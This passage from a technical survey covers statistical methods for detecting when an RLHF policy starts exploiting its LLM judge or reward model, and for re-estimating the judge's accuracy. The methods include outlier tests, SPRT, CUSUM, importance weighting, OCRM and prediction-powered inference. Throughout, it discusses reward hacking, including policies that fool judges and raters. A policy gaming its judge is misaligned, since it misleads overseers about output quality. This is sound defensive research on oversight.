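2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance to the nearest output of the initial policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

The index grows with the number of outputs, so every check has to use the same number of outputs. The suggested rule is to stop training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

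Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a significance test. They calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the initial policy's outputs in the compressed space. The squared distance of a new output s is then

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the initial outputs varied little. If the initial outputs follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new output can be assigned a p-value. The warning signal is the share of outputs with a p-value below 0.01. This share should be about 1% for the initial policy, but Miao and colleagues discard extreme initial outputs before fitting the distribution, which could make it higher. A team would need to measure the starting share on fresh outputs from the initial policy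 before choosing an alarm level.

In experiments with four language models, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues checked what the share meant by asking GPT-4 to look for known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. In their plots, the outputs with these faults lie well away from the rest. The check used no human labels, though, and GPT-4 looked only for faults on its list. The method might miss other kinds of fault, such as Wang's wrong sums, which read like any other attempt.

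The outlier check also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in the internal space of an ordinary reward model are often good outputs. A team can keep its own judge and train an InfoRM model just for monitoring, as *InfoRM* did, but training that model requires human preference data.

#### When the judge itself changes

Most of these signals assume the judge stays the same. A judge that runs on another company's servers may change without notice, and old human labels are enough to detect this. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so any lasting change in the scores must come from the judge. For the same reason, anchors can't reveal a change in the policy, because a frozen judge would keep giving them the same scores even if it accepted more and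 more wrong answers from the policy.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

If a policy writes 1,000 outputs and the judge accepts 750 of them, people might agree with the judge on 878 of the outputs or on only 650. The KL divergence, scores and outliers would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the outputs and the models. An alarm based on them would therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

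In the earlier example, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 55% to 75%, which could happen in three ways. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it is now 88% accurate. If the policy has learned to fool it, it is 65% accurate. If accepted and rejected outputs are each as likely to be good as they were before, it is 84% accurate.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about what has changed, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they also determine how likely each label is for each new input. They also show that two common assumptions give different accuracies for the same data. One is that the label probabilities for a given input stay the same while the mix of inputs changes. The other is that the proportions of good and bad items change, but each kind looks as it did before. Their own method also relies on an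 assumption about the change, and they say the method must fail for some kinds of change.

In principle, a team could keep using old labels by giving more weight to those on the kinds of text that the policy now prefers, because people's opinion of a particular text doesn't change when the policy writes it more often. This works if the calibration policy could also have produced everything the current policy writes. That condition usually holds in theory, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. But at a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical current response is about 22,000 times less likely under the calibration policy than under the current one, and 200 old labels probably include nothing like it. A fall in the effective sample size of the reweighted labels is a warning that the old labels no longer cover what the policy writes.

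### Tests on a steady trickle of human labels

A team can have people label a few randomly chosen current outputs at regular intervals, without waiting for a warning. Each label shows whether the judge agrees with a person. The statistical problem is to detect a fall in agreement quickly without raising a false alarm whenever a few disagreements occur close together by chance.

#### The sequential probability ratio test

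The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two specific possibilities, such as a judge accuracy of 80% and one of 70%. The team keeps a running total, adding ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134 each time the judge agrees with the human and ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.405 each time it disagrees. The team raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(20) = 3.00. If accuracy is still 80%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the test runs.

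Eight disagreements in a row would trigger the alarm immediately. After 100 labels, it takes 31 disagreements.

If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the average change in the total per label is

0.70 × (−0.134) + 0.30 × 0.405 = 0.0282,

so the alarm takes about ln(20)/0.0282 = 106 labels on average. For a fall to 75%, the same calculation with new step sizes gives 0.0074 per label and 406 labels. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the cost. The number of labels also varies a lot from one run to the next. With a fall to 70%, the alarm comes within the first 100 labels only about 60% of the time.

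Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the team stops and concludes that accuracy hasn't fallen. If a one-in-five chance of missing the fall is acceptable, the test takes about 68 labels on average when accuracy is 70% and 52 when it is still 80%. The test suits a single decision, but during training the judge's accuracy may fall the day after the team concludes that it hasn't.

#### CUSUM

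A test that is left running is also slow to detect a later drop in accuracy. While the judge is still 80% accurate, the SPRT total falls by an average of 0.026 per label, reaching about −7.7 after 300 labels. If accuracy then drops to 70%, the total has to recover from that low point, so the alarm takes about 380 more labels instead of the 106 it would take from zero.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, never lets the total go below zero, so good results early in training can't delay a later alarm. In the example, CUSUM would raise the alarm after at most about 106 further labels on average, however long the judge had been accurate.

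The drawback is a weaker guarantee about false alarms. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise one, so the useful measure is the average number of labels before that happens. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Lorden (1971) that guarantees an average of at least 1/α labels, where α is the error level of the underlying test, or only 20 labels at 5%. The real average in this example is several hundred, but a team that wanted a guarantee of 1,000 would have to raise the threshold from 3.00 to ln(1,000) = 6.91. Detecting a fall to 70% could then take up to 245 labels on average.

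#### Anytime-valid tests

The SPRT and CUSUM calculations above assume that the judge's original accuracy was exactly 80%. A team has only an estimate from its calibration set, and it rarely knows in advance how far accuracy might fall. Computing an ordinary confidence interval after each new batch of labels, and raising an alarm when the old accuracy falls outside it, produces too many false alarms because each check is another chance for random variation to trigger one. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this procedure with a 10% error level and up to 1,000 observations, the false-alarm rate soon passed 10%. Dividing the error level among the checks controls the rate but makes the intervals much wider.

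Their alternative is an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often one looks at the data. Applied to a judge, it works as follows:

1. Use the calibration set to compute an upper confidence limit on the judge's original error rate.
2. After each batch of new labels, compute a lower confidence limit on the current error rate, using a method that is valid for all batches at once.
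3. Raise the alarm when the lower limit is higher than the upper limit plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error levels of the two limits. The test does not respond to changes that do not affect the error rate, and it works even if the outputs keep changing while people label them. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it only on simulated data and image classifiers, where nothing was learning to exploit the model.

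Allowing for uncertainty in the judge's original error rate increases the number of new labels needed to detect a change. If a judge got 20% of 200 calibration outputs wrong, the upper limit on its original error rate is about 25.5%, using an ordinary 97.5% limit. If its error rate then rises to 25%, it is still below that limit, so no number of new labels is likely to raise the alarm, even with a tolerance of zero. If it rises to 30%, the team would need about 400 new labels before an ordinary lower limit on the current error rate typically passed 25.5%, and an anytime-valid limit would need more. With 1,000 calibration labels, the team would need only about 140 new labels to detect the same rise. Part of the budget for detecting a stale calibration therefore has to go into the original calibration set.

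When outputs keep changing, the test reacts slowly because it tracks the average error rate over all the labels since monitoring began. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time for 300 labels and then 40% of the time for the next 100, the average is still 25%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every label to avoid this, as CUSUM does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related approach that, on average, detects larger rises in error sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts the running-average test to use a model's predictions alongside a small number of true labels.

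### What a check of 100 labels can detect

Suppose a team knows that its judge was 80% accurate and has people label one batch of 100 current outputs. The team raises an alarm if the judge is wrong on 28 or more. If accuracy hasn't changed, this check gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. The table compares it with an SPRT set up for the exact drop in accuracy that occurred.

| Judge's accuracy now | Chance that 100 labels raise the alarm | Average labels needed by the SPRT |
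|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10% | 2,450 |
| 75% | 28% | 406 |
| 70% | 70% | 106 |
| 65% | 94% | 49 |
| 60% | over 99% | 29 |

A hundred labels are enough to detect a collapse like those in Wang's runs, but usually not enough to detect a five-point drop in the judge's accuracy. Missing that drop still matters if the team combines the judge's verdicts with human ones, because a judge that has slipped from 80% to 75% will get about 26% more weight than it should.

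The table also assumes that the annotators are always right. If they make mistakes on 10% of outputs, independently of the judge, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with them 74% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy agrees 66% of the time. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and the SPRT needs about 190 labels on average instead of 106.

Testing the false-positive rate alone can take fewer labels. In the example where the judge's accuracy fell from 85% to 65%, an SPRT on accuracy would take about 25 labels. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 60%, and an SPRT on that rate would take about eight outputs that people call bad, or about 16 labels if half of all outputs are bad.

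Failures that affect only one kind of prompt are easier to miss. Suppose the 100 labels cover five kinds of prompt equally, and the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% on one of them. Its overall accuracy is then 74%, and the check has only about a 36% chance of raising the alarm. If the team instead tests each kind separately and raises the alarm when the judge is wrong on at least nine of the 20 outputs for any one kind, it has a 75% chance of catching the failure. The total false-alarm rate stays at about 5%.

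All of these tests detect a rise in disagreement between the judge and the annotators. If the policy learns to mislead both, agreement stays high and the tests miss the problem. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used two-dimensional images to rate a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object instead of towards it, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues also note that some annotators now use chatbots to do their work, so a "human" label may come from a model with the same blind spots as the judge.

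## Reweighting old human labels to match the current policy

When a test shows that the judge has become less accurate, the cheapest response is to reuse the labels the team already has. Importance weighting gives more weight to labels on the kinds of output the current policy produces more often. A team can use the weights to estimate the judge's current error rate or to retrain the judge on the kind of output it now scores. The method is mathematically sound under certain assumptions, but the weights quickly lose precision as the policy changes, and they probably explain little of the gain in the main experiment on language models.

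### The weighted loss

An importance weight is the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the old policy wrote an answer 2% of the time and the current policy writes it 6% of the time, the answer's weight is 3. The weighted average over old outputs equals, in expectation, the average over current outputs. To estimate the judge's current error rate, a team adds up the weights of the calibration outputs that the judge got wrong and divides by the sum of all the weights.

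Retraining a reward model needs a weight for each pair of answers. If a person preferred answer a to answer b, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)),

which is small when the model already scores a well above b. The probability that a given pair enters the data is the product of four things: the probability of the prompt s, the policy's probability of writing a, its probability of writing b, and the probability that a person prefers a. Dividing this product for the current policy by the same product for the old policy cancels the prompt and the person, which leaves

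w = [π_now(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × [π_now(b|s) / π_old(b|s)].

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives this weight and retrains the reward model by minimising the average of w × ℓ over the old pairs. Calculating the weight requires the old policy's probability for every labelled answer, so a team has to save either that policy or the probabilities, and can't use preference data from unknown sources.

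Both cancellations assume that the prompts come from the same mix as before and that people give the same verdict on the same two answers. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. The second assumption fails if the team hires different annotators or rewrites their instructions. It can also fail with the same annotators, since a change in their state can shift their preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyzes this effect and finds that if such a shift changes the reward difference between two answers by Δr, an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty of strength λ changes their relative odds by a factor of e^(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1, a Δr of 0.2 changes the odds more than sevenfold. Importance weights can't correct a shift in preferences because they contain only the policies' probabilities.

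### Why the judge has to be imperfect for weights to help

Suppose answers are 50, 150 or 250 words long. People prefer a 150-word answer to either of the others 90% of the time and are indifferent between 50 and 250 words. The old policy writes these lengths 45%, 50% and 5% of the time, and the current policy writes them 5%, 50% and 45% of the time.

A crude judge scores an answer only by multiplying its length by a constant. Most of the old pairs compare 50 words with 150, and there people prefer the longer answer, so the best constant is positive. The judge gives 150 words about a 75% chance of beating 50, and 250 words the same chance of beating 150. But most of the current policy's pairs compare 150 words with 250, and there people prefer the shorter answer. Reweighting the old pairs corrects this. An old pair of 150 and 250 words gets a weight of (0.50 × 0.45)/(0.50 × 0.05) = 9, and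 an old pair of 50 and 150 words gets 1/9. The retrained judge has a negative constant and prefers the shorter answer with 75% confidence. It is now wrong about most of the old policy's pairs, but that policy is no longer being trained.

A better judge could score each length separately. Scores of 0, 2.2 and 0 reproduce all of these preferences exactly, so they are best for both policies, and the weights would only add noise.

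The crude judge is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's preferences everywhere. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the distinction between misspecified and well-specified models to Shimodaira (2000), who studied weighted fitting for misspecified ones. For well-specified models, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that unweighted fitting needs fewer samples than weighted fitting.

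Ackermann and colleagues assume that every practical reward model is misspecified. If so, collecting more labels on the old policy's outputs doesn't solve the problem, because even with unlimited labels the model converges to the best fit for those outputs, not the current policy's. How far this applies to a large neural network is uncertain. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed* describes experiments in which weights affected a neural classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A reward model that already predicts every old label correctly and confidently has almost no loss left to reweight.

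### Judges that compare two answers directly

A reward model that can give each answer any score may still fit the labels poorly, because the Bradley-Terry formula can't express every pattern of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three equally large groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle: two-thirds prefer answer 2 to answer 1, two-thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and two-thirds prefer answer 3 to answer 2. If a policy writes all three equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, and the best reward model gives them equal scores. If the policy stops writing answer 3, the best model scores answer 2 higher than answer 1 by ln 2, or 0.69, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

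Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers the policy writes. When the model can't fit people's preferences exactly, changing how often the policy writes each answer therefore changes the best-fitting scores.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best prediction for a pair is that probability, which doesn't depend on how often the policy writes either answer. They conclude that a team running several rounds of training could keep its preference model and add new data to it, but would have to relearn a reward model completely.

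Some prompted judges already work this way, but the argument doesn't remove the need to re-audit them, because it applies only to the ideal model. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate model trained on limited data may still depend on where the data came from, though they expect the dependence to be much weaker. Their experiment compares policies trained on a summarisation task, which doesn't test that expectation. Drift can also make a real pairwise judge less accurate, as it can any frozen judge.

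### How quickly the labels lose their value

Weighted estimates are less precise than unweighted ones because a few labels with large weights dominate them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. For n labels, it is

n × (average weight)² / (average squared weight).

The KL divergence gives a rough idea of this number in advance. Suppose the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution with variance σ² over the old outputs. The average weight over old outputs must be 1, so the mean of the log-weight must be −σ²/2. Over the current policy's outputs, the mean of the log-weight is +σ²/2, and this mean is by definition the KL divergence. The variance is therefore twice the KL, and the average squared weight works out as e^(σ²). This gives

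effective sample size ≈ n × e^(−2 × KL).

The loss is greater for pairs. A pair contains two responses, so its KL is twice the per-response KL, and the exponent becomes −4 × the per-response KL.

| KL per response (nats) | Value of 10,000 labels on single outputs | Value of 10,000 labels on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,190 | 6,700 |
| 0.5 | 3,680 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 1,350 | 183 |
| 2 | 183 | 3 |
| 5 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

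A calibration set of 200 labels can estimate a judge's accuracy of 85% to within about 5 percentage points. After reweighting to a policy 1 nat away, the set is as informative as about 27 labels, and the margin of error grows to about 13 points. One of Wang's judges started to fail in a range that begins at 5 nats, and at that distance a calibration set of ordinary size would be useless.

The normal distribution is only an approximation, and real weights may be more or less even than it implies. Computing the effective sample size from the actual weights only partly solves this. At 5 nats, the same approximation implies that about 8 in every 10,000 outputs carry half of the total weight. A set of 200 labels will probably contain none of them, so its weights will look too even and the computed effective sample size will be too high.

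Collecting more labels on old outputs is a poor remedy, because for pairs at 1 nat a team would need about 55 old labels to match one new one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this with a theoretical bound on the error of the whole training process. More preference data improves the reward model's fit to the outputs it was trained on, but only data closer to the policy's own outputs reduces the mismatch with the policy. The analysis doesn't give a rule for how many labels to collect.

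Raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1 makes the weights less extreme. Setting η = 1 keeps the full correction, and η = 0 makes all the weights equal. For pairs at 1 nat, η = 0.5 raises the effective sample size of 10,000 labels from 183 to about 3,680. It also introduces bias, because the weighted labels no longer represent the current policy.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

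Ackermann and colleagues built this idea into a training method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It works in stages:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the initial policy, collect labels for them, and train a reward model. No weights are needed yet.
2. Train the policy on the reward model's scores for 100,000 samples. Subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the policy at the start of the stage.
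3. Compute how probable each labelled answer is under the current policy, and use this to calculate the weights.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same labels with these weights.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and start the next stage.

Ordinary training keeps the initial policy as the reference throughout. Ackermann and colleagues move the reference because they expect the retrained reward model to be accurate near the current policy. They train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO uses a second network, the value function, to predict each response's reward, and reinforces responses that do better than predicted. OCRM resets the value function and the optimiser at every new stage.

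The method does well on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a square. The reward model has only one hidden layer of four units, and the initial policy covers most of the square. As the policy moved, the reward model ranked its new actions less and less accurately, and ordinary PPO stagnated. Retraining the reward model with the full weights restored its accuracy, and after three stages the policy was close to optimal. These conditions are ideal for importance weighting, because the reward model is clearly misspecified and the old data cover the places the policy goes.

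For the language-model experiments, the policies summarised Reddit posts or answered short chat requests. Another reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the gold labels for 278,496 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher, so there were no human labels and no annotator errors. The same gold model also measured how often a trained policy's answer beat a reference answer:

| Task and policy | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
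|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

For the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, both the baseline and OCRM used a different algorithm, GRPO. On summaries, two stages of OCRM beat PPO while using 200,000 training samples to PPO's 300,000. The gains on chat were only two to four points. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, because DPO reached 64.8% on the same task without reinforcement learning.

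OCRM also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and the final verdicts. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages of OCRM. In a separate run, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it only to 74.9%.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

In all the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues set the exponent η to 0.001 and used a modified ratio that can't exceed 10, so the largest possible weight was 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that had become 485 million times less probable under the current policy still had a weight of 0.98. Some old pairs may have become far less probable than that during training, but even a pair that had become e^300 times less probable would have a weight of 0.74, and the weight would fall to one half only at e^693 times. The retrained reward model therefore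 learned from nearly the same data as the original one.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that for chat answers of 106 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), applying this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens. But a pair of such answers has 212 tokens, so averaging over them would require an exponent of about 0.005, nearly five times as large.

The ablations, in which they changed one part of PPO at a time, point to a different source for most of the gain. These are single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B:

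| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO, and 7.9 of the 12.1 points that three-stage OCRM gained. The remaining 1.1 or 4.2 points must come from everything else that OCRM changes, including the weights, the resets and the retraining itself. Retraining might help even without the weights, because fitting a reward model again on the same labels can change its mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old mistakes may then have to improve in other ways. This is a guess, and no run tested it by retraining the reward model with all the weights equal to 1.

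Moving the reference seems to do more than weaken the KL penalty, although it does let the policy move further from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by running PPO with weaker and stronger penalties. The best setting improved PPO's gold score but didn't reach OCRM's, even though they hadn't tuned the penalty for OCRM.

Changing the exponent tests the weights more directly. With two stages, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. The win rate had no steady trend as the weights became stronger, though one would expect a trend if they were responsible for the gain. The differences between exponents are about as large as those between repeated runs of the same method, so these results don't show that the weights help or hurt.

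OCRM also kept its advantage over PPO with fewer labelled pairs. Ackermann and colleagues present this as reassuring because importance weighting normally works less well when data are scarce, but one would also expect this result from weights that hardly differ.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), an earlier method that the study includes as a baseline, weights each DPO training pair by its probability under the current policy but doesn't divide by its probability under the old policy. This corrects for the change in policy only if the old policy was equally likely to write every answer. WPO beat plain DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three. These results are weak evidence about proper importance weights, but they don't support using them.

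The experiments give good reason to try a moving KL reference, but they don't show that reweighted old labels can keep a language-model judge accurate while a policy trains against it.

### Why longer intervals did better

Ackermann and colleagues also varied how long the policy trained before each retraining of the reward model. Retraining every 100,000 samples gave a better final gold score than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000, and a better score at the same KL divergence, even though more frequent retraining might be expected to keep the reward model closer to the policy. Retraining every 10,000 samples did much worse.

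Their explanation is that every retraining also resets the value function. In three runs with the longest interval, the value function's error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset. During that time, PPO miscalculates which responses were better than expected and reinforces the wrong ones. This affects a fifth of training with an interval of 100,000 samples and four-fifths with 25,000. With 10,000, the value function never recovers.

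The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes several things at once, because a shorter interval also moves the KL reference more often. Ackermann and colleagues didn't try short intervals without the resets, or with GRPO, which has no value function. They note that short intervals did better early on, so a team that can run only a few updates might prefer them.

This result gives little guidance on how often to re-audit. The retraining used old labels with nearly equal weights, so frequent retraining did considerable harm and gave the reward model almost no new information. A re-audit that only measures the judge leaves the value function unchanged and avoids that harm. Experiments that collect new labels in each round need to be considered separately.

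Retraining added a modest amount of computing time. With Pythia 1B on eight GPUs, each retraining took about 52 minutes, including 10 to compute the weights, and the whole three-stage run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

### Adapting the judge to unlabelled outputs

Importance weights use old outputs only. A team can also use the current policy's outputs without having people label them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, do this with a method called DIAL. They give the reward model a second output, a critic, and alternate between three kinds of update:

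1. Train the critic to give old outputs higher scores than current ones. The gap between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move one set of points to turn it into the other. Here the points are the reward model's internal representations of the outputs.
2. Change the reward model's internal representations to shrink that gap.
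3. Train the reward model on the old human labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

This method trains the reward model to represent old and current outputs in the same way, so that what it learns from the old labels also applies to the current outputs. It uses no probability ratio, so it avoids the collapse in effective sample size.

Wu and Choudhury tried this during PPO training on XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, the policy answered every prompt once and DIAL adapted the reward model to the answers. A larger Llama model determined the true reward by judging whether the policy had complied or refused. Over three runs, policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those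 trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

The task is favourable because each prompt has only two kinds of response and a small policy can't drift in many directions. Wu and Choudhury also had to halve the learning rates every five epochs to keep DIAL stable. The same schedule didn't help when they used the fixed reward model.

Their other experiments, which involve no policy training, show the limits more clearly. A reward model trained on English preferences and adapted to unlabelled Korean, Thai and Chinese text came close to one trained on labels in those languages. But when they trained a model on short fragments of student arguments and tested it on full essays, adaptation raised its correlation with human scores only from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labelled essays. Unlabelled data made up for much of the missing human input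 when mainly the language changed, but for very little when the task became harder.

Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new outputs is at most the error on old outputs plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, where K limits how fast the reward model's score can change. The proof accounts for where the outputs lie but not for which ones people prefer, so the bound holds only if similar pairs get similar human verdicts in both sets. In their example of how this can fail, the old task is to spot a vegetable among fruits and the new one is to spot a fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruits with vegetables and learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit.

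A policy that exploits the judge creates the same problem. Its new wrong answers already resemble the correct ones that people approved, and pulling the representations closer together could make the judge more likely to accept the wrong ones.

Other ways of using unlabelled outputs have had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a method that samples ten answers to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as the better one. Policies trained this way did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. If a policy makes the same mistake in most of its answers, this method labels an answer with that mistake as the better one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's own internal states into the reward model, and reports significant gains with little extra computation.

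## Estimating the judge's current error from a small set of new labels

Once the policy has moved a few nats, reweighting the old labels leaves almost no effective sample, so people have to label some of the policy's current outputs. A team can usually afford a few hundred such labels, while the judge can score thousands of these outputs at little cost. Several statistical methods combine the two, using the labels to remove the judge's bias and the judge's verdicts to reduce the sampling error from having so few labels.

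### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed their method for scientists who have a model that predicts an expensive measurement, such as the structure of a protein. With an AI judge, the expensive measurement is the human verdict. Let f be the judge's verdict on an output and Y the human one, with 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". The team samples outputs from the current policy, has the judge score all of them, and has people label n of them chosen at random. The other N outputs have only the judge's verdict. The estimate is then

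share of good outputs = (average of f over the N unlabelled outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled outputs).

The subtracted average is the correction. It measures how much too generous the judge is on the outputs that people checked. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

With a large N, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Var(f − Y), which is small when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

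Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 current outputs. In an audit of 200 more, it passes 12% that people fail, and fails 2% that people pass. The correction is 12 − 2 = 10 points, so the estimated share of good outputs is 70%. The variance of f − Y is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the standard error is

√(0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.026.

The 200 labels alone would also give about 70%, but with a standard error of √(0.21/200) = 0.032. Reaching 0.026 without the judge would take about 315 labels, so adding the judge's verdicts reduces the standard error as much as about 115 extra labels would. The 95% interval for the estimate that uses both runs from about 65% to 75%.

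Adding unlabelled outputs improves the estimate of the policy's quality but barely improves the estimate of the judge's own accuracy. The judge agreed with people on 172 of the 200 outputs, or 86%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. It passed 24 of the 60 outputs that people failed, a false-positive rate of 40% with a standard error of 6.3 points. A team that needs a precise false-positive rate has to collect more human labels on bad outputs.

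The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. Both sets should therefore come from the same saved version of the policy, with the same mix of prompts and the same sampling settings. If people take two days to label the outputs while training continues, the estimate describes the policy from two days earlier. A team that labels some kinds of output more often than others has to weight the labels to correct for this. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift, but for a policy that is still changing, this would mean going back to importance weights.

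### Choosing how much to trust the judge

Plain prediction-powered inference takes the judge's verdicts at face value before correcting them. If the judge is poor, the result can be less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ to fix this:

estimate = (average of Y over the labelled outputs) + λ × (average of f over the unlabelled outputs − average of f over the labelled outputs).

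With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 this is the original method. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)).

Yes-or-no verdicts make this easier to see. Suppose the judge also passed 80% of the 200 audited outputs. People then accepted 136 of the 160 outputs it passed (85%) and 4 of the 40 it failed (10%). People were 75 percentage points more likely to accept an output if the judge passed it, so a pass from the judge should count for about 0.75 of a human pass. Dividing 0.75 by 1 + 200/10,000 gives λ = 0.74. The standard error falls from 0.0258 to 0.0247, making the estimate as precise as one from about 345 human labels alone.

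When the judge gives scores, a single weight may be too crude. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each score with an estimate of the average human rating for outputs with that score. In its simulations, estimating this average with a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between judge scores and human ratings wasn't a straight line. For yes-or-no verdicts, the method and a well-tuned PPI++ are equivalent in large samples.

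### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The older approach comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the equation that links the share of outputs a judge accepts to its two error rates:

share of good outputs = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the audit, the judge passed 136 of the 140 good outputs, a true-positive rate of 97%. The estimate is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.97 − 0.40), which is again 70%. Dividing by 0.57 magnifies the sampling errors in the numerator, and the standard error is 0.038, larger than with the 200 labels alone.

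Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes the judge is better than chance and both methods use the same random sample of labels. The next table compares the methods for 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs. It includes the invented judge from earlier, before and after the policy learned to exploit it.

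| Judge and outputs | Labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good and 20% of bad outputs; half are good | 3.5 points | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Audit example: passes 97% of good and 40% of bad; 70% are good | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Exploited: passes 90% of good and 60% of bad; half are good | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The figures are standard errors. The judge improves the estimate least when the policy is exploiting it. With PPI++, 200 human labels give about the same precision as 389 labels without the judge before the exploitation, but only about 227 afterwards. If a team sizes its audits by how useful the judge was early in training, later audits will be less precise than planned.

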